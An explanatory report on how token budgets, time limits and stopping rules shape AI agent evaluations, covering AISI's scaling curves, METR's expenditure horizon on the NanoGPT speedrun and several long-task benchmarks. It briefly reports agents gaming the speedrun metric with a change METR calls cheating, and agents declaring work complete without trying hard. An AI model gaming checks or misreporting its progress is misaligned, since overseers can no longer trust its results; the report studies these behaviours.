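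Success on a single task rises less smoothly with the token budget than the overall success rate does. In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found that the number of tokens an agent needs to solve a given task varies fairly little between runs on a logarithmic scale. A cap well below that number almost always causes failure, and one well above it makes little difference. The overall success rate rises steadily because tasks need very different numbers of tokens, so each increase in the budget lets the agent solve a few more.

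### Where the curves flattened

McFadyen and colleagues count a curve as plateaued if it is rising by less than 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens when it reaches the cap. They measure the slope over the last doubling of the budget, over which that rate amounts to a rise of 0.3 points. By this test, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten models with results on the cyber suite were still improving at 50 million. But the threshold is low. Each model made 430 TerminalBench runs in each feedback condition, so two successes during the last doubling would be enough for it to count as still improving.

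On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving early, while the newer ones mostly continued to improve. On HealthBench, all six models plateaued within the usual 16,000 tokens. Under the scoring rule, a HealthBench run gets no credit until it reaches its best answer, which would exaggerate any late improvement. Even so, the average gain was 0.3 points.

But hardly any of these runs used the larger budget. The harness stopped every HealthBench run without feedback, and 99.5% of those with feedback, because the agent was repeating itself. The flat curve shows that the agents ran out of new answers early, not that they did 10 million tokens of work without improving. TerminalBench tests the budget more directly, since 34.5% of its runs without feedback used all their tokens.

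HealthBench results improved when the researchers divided the same budget among ten separate attempts. They counted an attempt as a success if its score beat the median, and the share of tasks with at least one success rose from 50% to 78%. Some of that rise may be noise from the grading. For a third of the answers checked, the model that graded HealthBench gave scores that differed from those of two stronger graders by more than 0.2 on a scale of about 0 to 1. The best of ten noisy scores tends to be too high, even if no single score is biased. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the errors average out because they go equally often in both directions, but that applies only to an average score.

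Dividing the token budget the same way raised the score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, but added only 3 to 6 points on the other three benchmarks in the main experiment. Grading errors were rare on Humanity's Last Exam. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did better with one long run than with ten short ones.

AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its work, for instance by running code. The results on Humanity's Last Exam fit this only partly, because the agents had no tools, yet extra tokens raised their scores by 8.3 points without feedback and 15.5 with it. Being told that an answer is wrong helps an agent that can keep guessing, but outside a test, an agent can get this feedback only where something can verify the answer.

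### Why caps affect long tasks first

A fixed budget is more likely to run out on tasks that would take a person longer. AISI compared human completion times with the fewest tokens any agent had needed to succeed, on 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own cyber tasks. The relationship is roughly a power law,

tokens needed = c × (human time)^α,

with a fitted exponent α of about 0.7 to 1.0. A task that takes people ten times as long therefore needs 10^0.7, or about 5 times, as many tokens at the lower exponent and 10 times as many at the higher one.

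Suppose a one-hour task needs 2 million tokens. A ten-hour task would then need 10 million tokens if the exponent is 0.7 and 20 million if it is 1. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, the agent could finish the short task but would run out of tokens an eighth to a quarter of the way through the long one. It would score 50% on a benchmark made up of these two tasks, even if it had the skill to do both.

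AISI also gives a rule of thumb that agents need thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. This is hard to reconcile with the fitted exponent. An hour is 60 times as long as a minute, so the fitted law implies that an hour-long task needs 18 to 60 times as many tokens. A thousandfold increase would need an exponent of about 1.7. The rule of thumb fits the law only if "thousands" means several hundred thousand.

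The fit has other weaknesses. AISI has tested only software and cyber tasks, and it notes that individual tasks vary widely around the trend. A task that no agent solved within its cap is missing from the data. Such tasks are likely to be long and to need many tokens, so the true exponent may be higher. The trend also has large exceptions. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the cyber suite's six longest tasks with only 2.5 million tokens, though each task would take an expert more than eight hours.

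An exponent of 1 would mean that agents use a constant number of tokens per hour of human work. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that this growth shouldn't count as inference scaling, since bigger tasks also cost more when people do them. It would reserve the term for gains from spending more relative to the human cost. Redwood illustrates the argument with invented data, and AISI's fit gives it some empirical support in two fields. The token cap is a problem for evaluators whether or not this growth counts as inference scaling.

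### Time horizons at 2.5 and 50 million tokens

AISI estimates time horizons much as METR does, but for an 80% chance of success. It usually caps each task at 2.5 million tokens. When it raised the cap to 50 million, the 80% horizon of the best models on cyber tasks rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours.

These increases are six- or sevenfold, with 20 times as many tokens. If the budget were the only obstacle, the power law would predict a horizon 20 times as long with an exponent of 1, and about 72 times as long with an exponent of 0.7. So agents evidently also fail long tasks for reasons that more tokens don't fix.

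The 14-hour figure is uncertain. According to AISI's earlier post, the longest task in the suite would take an expert an estimated 12 hours, only six tasks would take eight hours or more, and horizons were impossible to calculate without the 2.5-million-token cap because the models succeeded too often. The later estimates come from a penalized logistic fit, which gives a finite answer even when a model almost never fails. Unless AISI had added longer tasks by then, 14 hours is an extrapolation. A 2-hour horizon at 2.5 million tokens also seems inconsistent with Mythos Preview's perfect record on the longest tasks, so the direction of the change is more reliable than either number.

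Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, saw a similar change with a 50% threshold. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of its study, reports that the horizon of GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when Lyptus repeated the model's failed runs with 10 million tokens. The original budget was 2 million tokens, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Repeating only the failures also gives the model a second chance, so some of this increase would have appeared without the extra tokens.

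The token budget also changes how fast AI seems to be improving. For models released over the past year, AISI's fitted trend in cyber horizons is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents ...* gives doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller one, a slightly bigger difference than 60%.

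In February 2026, AISI estimated from models since late 2024 that cyber horizons were doubling every 4.7 months, also at a cap of 2.5 million tokens. The 60% can't be used to correct that estimate, because newer models had already made the trend faster at the same cap.

Newer models gain more from a larger budget mainly because they can solve harder tasks and solve them more consistently. On the cyber suite, newer models' scores tended to rise more steeply with extra tokens. The pattern was weaker on FrontierMath and TerminalBench, and McFadyen and colleagues found little sign of it on the other three benchmarks they checked. A low cap can therefore hide progress in one field and measure it accurately in another.

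### The case for caps

AISI still uses its 2.5-million-token cap for some purposes, although it says the cap understates what models can do. One reason is that a benchmark stops being informative once every strong model succeeds at every task, and a tight budget brings back some failures. This works only for a while, as Mythos Preview's results on the longest tasks show. The alternative is to use harder tasks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that those two models solved a new test in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

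A constant cap also lets evaluators compare models from different years. On The Last Ones, AISI found that the average number of steps completed with 10 million tokens rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The budget was the same for both models, so extra tokens can't explain the improvement. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a cybersecurity model, fixes and publishes its budget because a score without one "measures the budget as much as the model".

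With a budget of 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most, so five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost around $3,550 per model. A government institute can afford that, but many evaluators have less money or more models to test. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes a leaderboard whose 21,730 runs cost $40,000, or under $2 each.

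Some long runs are also wasteful. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that token use in programming tasks varied widely between runs, and that runs that used more tokens weren't more successful. An agent may use more tokens because it is stuck. This doesn't contradict AISI's curves, which concern how many tokens an agent is allowed to use, since agents that finish early don't use the rest.

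AISI and Irregular suggest choosing a budget by the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This figure is high at small budgets because few runs succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then eventually rises again as more of the money goes to runs that won't recover. The budget where it is lowest is good for someone who wants solved tasks cheaply, but too low for measuring the most a model can do. Total cost is still rising at that budget, so the number of successes must be rising by the same percentage to keep the ratio at its minimum.

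### The case for curves

Because AISI studies dangerous capabilities, the most a model can do matters a great deal. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, which could change a risk assessment. A curve of success rate against token budget would show both figures. Results at small budgets matter for assessing misuse by people with little money, and results at large budgets matter for assessing attackers with large resources.

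In a 2026 conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, AI researcher Noam Brown proposed plotting performance against computing power. Brown says in the abstract that single scores obscure trends in both capability and safety. He also proposed updating benchmarks and companies' safety frameworks to allow for realistic use of very large budgets.

The range of token budgets that evaluations need to test will keep changing. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds that scores plateaued beyond some number of tokens in every release period it examined, but that this number grew over time. AISI is trying to identify "minimum informative budgets", at which more tokens no longer let a model solve harder tasks.

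To plot a curve for agents that know their budget, as METR recommends, an evaluator would have to run them separately at each budget. The smaller budgets would add relatively few tokens. For example, adding runs at 1 and 10 million tokens to one at 50 million increases the maximum total by only 22%.

Measuring performance at the largest token budgets is expensive, but there may be ways to estimate it from less data. Jorgensen and colleagues could distinguish successive generations of models from 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens, whereas their full evaluation had 535 runs with up to 50 million tokens each. But they also found that new models solve new tasks that are hard to predict, so short runs may miss the successes that a risk assessment is meant to find. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes a tool that saves money more cautiously, by stopping tests where an estimate is already precise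 or stable and continuing them where it is uncertain.

Limits are easy to report, but evaluators often leave them out. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 papers, announcements and leaderboards that reported results on these benchmarks. Of these, 42 gave no token budget, 47 gave no time limit and 57 gave no limit on turns.

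## METR's comparison of humans and agents at equal spending

A curve like AISI's shows how much an agent gains from a larger budget, but not whether a person could have done more with the same money. METR made that comparison in *Expenditure Horizon* (Cunningham, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), using a contest to speed up the training of a small language model. On a budget of about $3,300, its best agent kept up with people. With $10,000, people would have got much further than the agent.

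### Different limits for people and agents

METR's better-known measure, the time horizon, rates agents by how long their tasks take people. It can't settle this question because the people and the agents work under different rules. To time the tasks, METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them roughly the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asks them to finish as quickly as possible. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the successful completion times.

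METR runs each agent six times on every task and checks afterwards whether it had enough tokens. An agent gets no credit for finishing faster within the token and time limits. METR doesn't publish the agents' running times, which depend so much on the provider that comparing them with human hours would partly measure server speed.

The human times are uncertain too. METR thinks they are probably too long, because the people it hires know less about each task than someone doing similar work in their own job. Leaving out failed attempts pushes the estimates down, since people who give up on a hard task would probably have needed longer than those who finished. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for the failures raised models' horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between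 people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time is much less sensitive, and changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

METR also points out that the time horizon doesn't fully specify how much humans or agents may spend. This matters little if agents stop improving at a small fraction of what a person would cost. If they are still improving when their cost reaches a person's, the result depends on how much the evaluator lets them spend.

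### The largest budget at which an agent keeps up

The expenditure horizon puts both sides on one scale, dollars, which can cover wages, tokens and the cost of running experiments. If s_A(x) and s_H(x) are the gains that an agent and a human make with a budget of x, METR defines the horizon as

x* = sup { x ≥ 0 : s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x) },

or, in words, the largest budget at which the agent does at least as well as the human. The word "largest" is needed because an agent's progress comes in jumps, so the two curves may cross more than once.

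A final crossing exists only if the agent's gains tail off faster than the human's. METR thinks this describes current agents well, and cites two earlier benchmarks, RE-Bench and PaperBench, on which agents beat people at small budgets and lost to them at large ones. METR uses an "apple-picking" model to explain why an agent that outdoes a person with $1,000 would not gain twice as much if run twice. In this model, an agent can find only certain kinds of improvement, which are the apples within its reach. It picks most of them quickly and cheaply on the first run, leaving few for the second. A person is slower but can find improvements that the agent can't.

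So the same agent will beat the same people on the same task if the evaluator sets a low limit, but lose to them if the limit is high.

The horizon is also a break-even point. A company that lets an agent spend up to its horizon gets the same result as it would from spending that money on human work, so it saves no money. METR defines the "cost saving" as the largest gap between what a human and an agent cost for the same result. That gap occurs at a smaller budget, where another dollar spent on the agent starts to buy less than another dollar spent on human work.

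### The NanoGPT speedrun

METR tried the method on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible on eight H100s. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

To estimate the cost of human progress, METR interviewed two leading contributors about six of their records. The contributors had spent 142 hours on these records and achieved a combined speedup of 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1% of speedup. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind each record from the code and related discussion. That gave about 10 hours per 1%, which METR multiplied by 1.58 because the model had underestimated the time spent on the six records. The result is about 16 hours per 1%, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500.

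Six models then each made one long run from record 78, which trains the speedrun's model in 85.56 seconds. Each run was limited to $10,000 and five days. Agents often declared themselves finished without having tried very hard, so the harness prompted them to continue until they reached a large token limit. METR had first started runs from record 12, but the models seemed to remember techniques from later records, and Opus 4.7 wrote that it was applying "known speedrun improvements". None of the models showed any knowledge of the records after 78.

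GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had horizons of $0. The other four ranged from $600 to $3,300, with GPT-5.5 at $2,300 and Opus 4.8 at the top. METR's figures make it possible to compare Opus 4.8 with a person at three budgets:

| Budget | Speedup by Opus 4.8 | Speedup by a human, at $2,500 per 1% |
|---|---|---|
| $120 | 0.12% | 0.05% |
| $3,300 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| $10,000 | about 1.5% | 4.0% |

Opus would look more than twice as good as a person under a $120 limit, but less than half as good under a $10,000 limit. The human figure for $120 is an average. That sum buys 48 minutes of a person's work, and the fastest of the six records took about five hours, so a person would most likely produce no improvement. The $10,000 figure assumes that progress continues to cost the same, as it did over the period METR studied, while the training time fell from about three minutes to a minute and a half.

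### Why two models' gains disappeared

METR's raw curves show the best score so far, and training times vary a little even when the code stays the same. An agent that tries enough variants will eventually get a lucky measurement, which appears on the curve as an improvement. The progress that GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 appeared to make during their runs may therefore reflect this noise.

Suppose, for example, that none of an agent's changes affects the code's speed, and that its speed measurements have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.3%. The best of 100 variants would then look about 0.75% faster than the starting code, and the best of 1,000 about 1% faster. The agent's score would rise with its budget even though the code had not become faster. This is a general risk for score curves on noisy tasks, and it increases with the budget.

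The agents were instructed to confirm promising changes with eight runs, which cuts random error by a factor of about 2.8. METR reran each solution at least 40 times if an agent claimed it made progress, and did the same for the three best intermediate solutions for every $500 spent. In these reruns, the gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared, while Opus 4.8 kept a speedup of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 kept one of about 1%.

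METR also asked the speedrun's maintainer which of the surviving changes the project would accept. The maintainer would have merged about 70% of the ideas, but these accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. One rejected change kept training past the planned end and stopped as soon as the model touched the target, which METR regards as a form of cheating. If only acceptable changes counted, Opus's gain would be about 0.9% and its horizon at most $2,250. A March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* reports a similar result on a software benchmark, where maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agents' changes that passed the tests.

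### Where the money went

Experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR gave each agent continuous access to 32 H100s. At the $2.50 to $3 per GPU-hour that PostTrainBench assumed, running them all for five days would cost $9,600 to $11,520, about the whole budget. The agents had little reason to be thrifty, and GPT-5.5 produced some 650 variants, mostly different combinations of a few settings. METR chose this generous set-up to save wall-clock time, because in earlier trials, agents that could run experiments in parallel waited less and used their tokens about twice as fast.

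The human contributors, by contrast, spent little on compute. One worked mostly on a single free GPU and spent about $3,000 over 18 records, or $170 each. METR leaves such costs out of the human price, but they are small compared with the roughly $3,600 of labour in an average record.

METR admits that its harness was probably inefficient, but doubts that a better one would change the horizons much. Even if Opus 4.8 had found its 1.5% improvement for free, a person could have matched it for 1.5 × $2,500 = $3,750, so the horizon could rise only from $3,300 to $3,750. It could rise further only if the agent used the savings to find more improvements. METR thinks this is unlikely, although the newer models were still making slow progress after spending thousands of dollars.

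### How far the horizons can be trusted

The price of human progress is a bigger problem. METR recalculated the horizons with a lower and a higher one:

| Human cost of a 1% speedup | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR says the models' ranking is roughly preserved, but GPT-5.5 is ahead in the first row. The $14,400 figure is also more than any run could spend, so METR presumably assumed that Opus would have found nothing more after $10,000.

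The true price is probably above $2,500. One contributor estimated about 500 hours of background thinking and discussion over a year, which METR didn't count. Spread over 18 records, that is 28 hours each, more than the 24 hours the two contributors reported for an average record. METR also left out the work of outside researchers whose papers inspired some of the records. A higher price would make the agents look better. However, some of the changes in record 78 came from AI, so agents may have already found some of the easier improvements.

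The comparison leaves out people working with AI, which The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents ...* calls perhaps the study's biggest limitation, because researchers typically use AI this way. METR would expect such teams to beat both people alone and agents alone if the people chose well when to use the AI, but it also cites evidence from 2025 that they can do worse than people alone. To test this, METR would need an experiment with the same kind of researchers working with and without AI, which is hard to organize.

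The study also has no results for Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, and developers have released stronger models than those it tested. The Decoder suggests that Opus 5 could do better partly because, according to Anthropic, it needs 26% fewer computing steps on average for similar performance. But model use accounted for only 10 to 30% of the cost of most runs, so a 26% saving on it would reduce the total by only 3 to 8%. Better ideas or fewer wasted experiments would help much more.

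The metric would stop working if an agent led humans at every budget, because the curves would have no final crossing and the horizon would have no finite value. METR notes that many definitions would count this as automated AI R&D if it were true across all of frontier AI research. METR suggests instead comparing how much a human and such an agent must spend to get the same result. For a speedup of 0.12%, a human would cost $300 and Opus 4.8 cost $120, a ratio of 2.5. This ratio stays finite however good the agent is, but it can change with the size of the speedup.

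### Longer tasks and newer models

METR returned to the subject in November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly ...* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which evaluates public models on work relevant to AI research. METR finds that these capabilities are growing fast but becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue ...* (2026), which retells an MIT Technology Review report, some capabilities are still improving exponentially. The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones.

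METR needed longer tasks. It had warned since May 2026 that its existing ones couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. But at $150 an hour, one human attempt at a 40-hour task costs $6,000, and a useful average takes several attempts. METR already relied on experts' estimates for some tasks without reliable human times, and the durations of the new, longer tasks are also estimates. If AISI's power law holds for these tasks, agents need larger budgets too, so a limit that was once high enough can start to cause failures.

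A larger budget may help agents little on tasks that depend on judgment. In one such task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. An agent on the NanoGPT speedrun can test a change in a couple of minutes and keep it if training gets faster. An agent that designs evaluations has no such test, so with ten times the budget it could write many more drafts and still have no good way to choose which to submit. Its score curve would also be slow to draw, because a METR staff member would have to read and grade a draft for every point.

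## Long-task benchmarks and how each one ends a run

Other groups besides METR needed longer tasks, and in 2026 several published benchmarks on which agents may work for hours. Their rules for stopping a run differ widely. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) stops agents after 90 minutes of command-line work. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) allows up to ten hours for whole software projects, such as building a C compiler. *EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) keeps agents working for at least twelve hours. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026), which tests agents that operate a desktop computer, limits steps instead of hours. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses how more than 2,000 runs ended on two more benchmarks, AutoLab and FrontierSWE.

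| Benchmark | What "long" means | Cutoff | Is the agent told? | What is graded | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* | 46 tasks; runs average 9.8 million tokens | 90 minutes | Not stated | Final state, with partial credit | Grok 4.5: 28.3% of tasks (October 2026) |
| *EdgeBench* | 134 tasks; experts need 57 hours on average | 12 hours, or 28 or 72 for some tasks | Not stated | Best result so far | Claude Opus 4.8: 51.3 out of 100 (July 2026) |
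| *SWE-Marathon* | 20 tasks; experts would need an estimated 40 to 400 hours | 2 to 10 hours | No | Final state, pass or fail | Under 30% of attempts (June 2026) |
| *OSWorld 2.0* | 108 tasks; people need a median of 1.6 hours | 150, 300 or 500 steps | Not stated in the main text | Final state, pass or fail and partial credit | Claude Opus 4.8: 20.6% of tasks (June 2026) |
| AutoLab | 36 research-engineering tasks; runs average 2 hours | 2 to 12 hours | Apparently | Best submission | – |
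| FrontierSWE | 34 software tasks; runs average 13 hours | 20 hours | Yes | Best submission | – |

The last two rows have no best score because Zheng and colleagues study how runs end rather than which model scores highest. The papers behind the other four rows didn't test GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, so current models may well score higher.

*AgencyBench* (2026) measures task length by the agent's tool calls and tokens, which average 90 and 1 million per task across its 138 tasks. Such figures depend heavily on the harness. On *SWE-Marathon*, GPT-5.5 used a median of 0.4 million tokens per attempt in Terminus 2, an open-source harness, and 4.8 million in Codex, OpenAI's own harness.

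### Cut off, stuck or stopped

A run can end with the task unfinished because the agent reached the limit while still making progress, because it was stuck, or because it chose to stop. The limit directly causes only the first of these. More time would not have helped a stuck agent, and an agent that quits with hours left was not cut off, although a stated deadline may have made it hurry.

The end of the transcript usually shows whether the agent chose to stop. In 86.7% of voluntary stops on AutoLab, the agent claimed the work was complete, and it mentioned the time in only 3.4%. If the transcript breaks off mid-task, the harness log should show whether the limit or a crash ended the run.

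For a run that reached the limit, the last stretch of work matters most. An agent that is making progress passes new tests, finishes more parts or raises its score, while a stuck agent often repeats itself. Desai and colleagues found one run with 877 identical tool calls in a row. Among Claude Code runs, the pass rate fell from 41.9% to 3.2% as the longest series of identical calls grew.

Other stalls are harder to judge, because an agent may try new ideas for an hour without improving its score and then improve it. Zheng and colleagues compared runs of the same model on the same task after the same amount of time. Each doubling of the time since a run's last improvement lowered the odds of another improvement soon by 26% on FrontierSWE and by 8% on AutoLab, though the AutoLab drop could be chance. A longer wait didn't make the next improvement smaller. The size of that improvement depended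 mainly on how far the run was below the level that other runs reached.

In one example, two runs by the same GLM model had each gone about a tenth of their time budget without improving. One had 65 points and later gained 22.7 more, while the other had 91 and gained 1.0. A transcript can therefore show that an agent has stalled, but not whether it would have improved with more time. To find out, an evaluator would have to let some of the interrupted runs continue.

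### Ninety minutes on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench

The tasks of Li and colleagues include repairing a climate-data pipeline, answering questions about four legal matters and playing Super Mario one move at a time. When a run ends, a program inspects the agent's files and other results, and scores each subtask from 0 to 1. The score for the whole task is the weighted average

R = Σ w_k r_k / Σ w_k,

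where r_k is the score on subtask k and w_k is its weight. An agent that has finished three of five equally weighted subtasks at the cutoff scores 0.6. A task counts as solved at 0.95 or above.

Partial credit shows differences that are lost in the pass rate. The 17 models solved the task in only 50 of 782 attempts (6.4%), but 62.8% of attempts scored between 0.05 and 0.95. Kimi K2.6 solved no tasks, yet it scored at least 0.75 on five of them.

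Li and colleagues count 518 timeouts among 660 unsolved attempts, or 79%. In another 124 attempts, or 19%, the agent stopped by itself, and harness errors ended the rest. These figures can't cover all 17 models, which together left 732 attempts unsolved. They are consistent with 15 models, excluding Grok 4.5 and one of the two GPT models tied for second place, so the best agents may have a different mix of failures.

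Timed-out attempts scored 0.10 to 0.35 on average, depending on the model. Li and colleagues describe these agents as still actively working and conclude that the main bottleneck is finishing long tasks in time. But the grading program runs only at the end, so a score of 0.3 could come from an agent that reached it in 20 minutes and then got stuck, or from one that was still gaining in the 89th minute. A follow-up, *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), recommends repeated checkpoints, which show whether progress continues, stalls or is lost.

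Some of the timeouts may come from how Li and colleagues designed the tasks. They repeatedly ran one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.5 hours per task, and adjusted the tasks until they were challenging but solvable in principle. They generated 120 candidates and kept 46. They attribute the cut only to "quality filtering", so it is unclear how many candidates they dropped because DeepSeek solved them too easily.

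When an agent fails a task in a 90-minute trial, the task may be hard or may just take longer than 90 minutes. Suppose DeepSeek would solve one task 20% of the time, always within an hour, and would solve another every time but need two and a half hours to do it. In 90-minute trials it would score 20% on the first task and zero on the second, so both would look challenging. Designers could therefore fix a task that was too easy by making it either harder or longer.

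Every task has a reference solution that gets full marks, but that doesn't show how long an agent needs to find one. The legal task has 70 stages and about 600 documents, so an agent with 90 minutes has an average of 77 seconds per stage. Agents still averaged at least half marks on it. Scores on the games, some of which reward surviving longer or clearing more levels, depend even more directly on how many moves an agent can make in the time limit.

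The evaluation then used the same 90-minute limit as the trials, so the task design made some timeouts likely. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their ranking partly reflects time efficiency. Their timing data also show, puzzlingly, that Tencent's Hy3 averaged 176 minutes per task, almost twice the limit, yet solved only one.

They also suggest that the benchmark measures whether agents can budget their time. That depends on whether the agents know the limit, which isn't stated in the paper. The task format comes from Terminal-Bench, and Desai and colleagues report that agents in Terminal-Bench aren't told their limit.

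### Agents that stop too early

Agents chose to end 124 attempts on *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, and 14 of those attempts had scores of at least 0.75. Seven models stopped on the legal task with scores between 0.80 and 0.87 and about 20 minutes left. When so many models stop at nearly the same point, the hidden checks may require something that is easy to miss in the instructions.

Desai and colleagues had GPT-5.5 assign a main cause to each of 526 failures on part of *SWE-Marathon*. It labelled 165 (31.4%) as timeouts and only 40 (7.6%) as premature termination, although the paper lists premature termination among the common causes of failure on the benchmark.

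The second figure probably understates how often agents stopped on their own. In another 219 failures, the agent's code didn't work, and some of those agents presumably submitted it with time left because they thought it worked. Nearly all the failures (99.6%) showed signs of inadequate checking.

Some of the timeouts on *SWE-Marathon* may also have come from agents that were stuck. Of 83 timeouts that Desai and colleagues audited, 63 occurred in Terminus 2, where 32% of tool calls exactly repeated an earlier call in the same run, compared with 4% in Claude Code. An agent may have good reason to repeat a call, though, such as to rerun tests after changing its code.

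Voluntary stops were much more common on AutoLab and FrontierSWE. Zheng and colleagues found that agents ended 66% of AutoLab runs themselves, typically after using a third of the allowed time. On FrontierSWE, 77% of runs ended before the 20-hour limit. Agents tended to stop soon after submitting work, even if it hadn't improved their score. On AutoLab, 26% of these final submissions were the run's best so far, compared with 47% of earlier ones.

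Many of these agents could probably have improved further. For each run that ended early, Zheng and colleagues looked for other runs by the same model on the same task that had a similar score at that moment and were still going. By the deadline, those runs had gained another 4.8 points on AutoLab and 7.2 on FrontierSWE. This evidence is indirect because nobody continued the runs that had stopped.

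Early stopping also changes the shape of a score curve. If a run keeps its best score after it ends, the slope of the average curve is

slope = share of runs still working × average rate of progress in those runs.

On AutoLab, the slope of the score curve fell from 79.7 points per full time budget early on to 9.1 in the last 40% of the time, a factor of about 8.8. The share of runs in which the agent was still working fell from 0.81 to 0.44, a factor of about 1.8. On a logarithmic scale, agents stopping accounts for 28% of the flattening, and slower progress among the agents that continued accounts for the rest. A plateau in such a curve doesn't necessarily mean that more work has stopped helping.

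The ranking of the seven models on AutoLab depends on whether unused time counts. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 typically stopped after 21% of the time budget. They came sixth and seventh in points gained over the whole budget, but first and second in points gained per hour of work. Agents usually make their fastest progress at the start, so the hourly rate favours models that stop early. But the two still ranked first and third when Zheng and colleagues compared all the models over the same early period.

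GPT-5.5 behaved differently on *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, where it worked for an average of 73 of the 90 minutes allowed. On AutoLab, 21% of the budget is 25 minutes for a two-hour task and two and a half hours for a twelve-hour one. The same model can seem to need more time on one benchmark and to stop too early on another, depending on the tasks and the time limit.

A harness can use some of the leftover time by starting a fresh run whenever an agent quits and keeping the best result. Zheng and colleagues estimated from recorded runs that this would add 4.4 points on AutoLab and 3.5 on FrontierSWE without extending the deadline. Restarting an agent that had stalled without quitting did not help in the same way, because it discarded work the agent could still build on.

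### Twelve hours on EdgeBench

The *EdgeBench* harness tries to prevent runs from ending early by blocking agents' attempts to stop and resuming runs that crash. Like AISI's tests at larger token budgets, it therefore measures what agents can do when they are kept working. Zhu and colleagues tested five models on the 134 tasks, planning three 12-hour runs for each model on each task. They also ran four of the models for 28 hours on 80 tasks and two for 72 hours on 18 tasks.

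The agents can submit work repeatedly and get feedback from hidden tests. Between submissions, the harness also grades snapshots of the work without showing the agent the results. The average of the best scores so far rose as follows:

| Time | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | GLM-5.1 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 39.0 | 36.8 | 29.7 | 26.0 | 23.3 |
| 4 hours | 45.7 | 42.1 | 34.0 | 30.4 | 27.1 |
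| 6 hours | 48.1 | 44.5 | 36.5 | 32.9 | 29.0 |
| 8 hours | 49.8 | 46.3 | 38.0 | 34.9 | 29.9 |
| 10 hours | 50.9 | 47.6 | 38.9 | 36.5 | 30.9 |
| 12 hours | 51.3 | 48.4 | 39.3 | 37.4 | 31.0 |

The models stay in the same order throughout, so a two-hour limit would have produced the same ranking, but with scores 24 to 30% below the final ones. Between 26 and 39% of the points gained after the second hour came after the sixth.

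Zhu and colleagues argue that short limits hide an agent's ability to learn from feedback. An agent needs time to explore, see what fails and change its strategy, and short tasks mostly test what the model already knows. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 reconstructed the first detected gravitational-wave signal from raw data. It made 224 submissions, but only 27 noticeably improved its best score. The largest jump, from 52.3 to 59.7, came between the fourth and fifth hours. GPT-5.5 had used the feedback to work out that the main bottleneck was its model of the two black holes' motion, which carried the most weight in the score. The final score was 67.0.

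The best score could also rise through luck, since a longer run allows more attempts. To test this, Zhu and colleagues gave Opus 4.8 twelve hours on each of 17 tasks, either in one continuous run or in six two-hour runs that each started from scratch. The continuous runs averaged 43.0, while the best short run on each task averaged 36.1. Luck can't easily explain that difference. Some of it may come from repeating set-up work in every short run, but the experiment supports the claim that agents build on their earlier work.

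Short runs can still be useful for measuring learning. Zhu and colleagues estimate that the learning speed of the leading models doubles about every three months, based on how much agents improve within two hours.

Their average curves closely follow the formula

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β),

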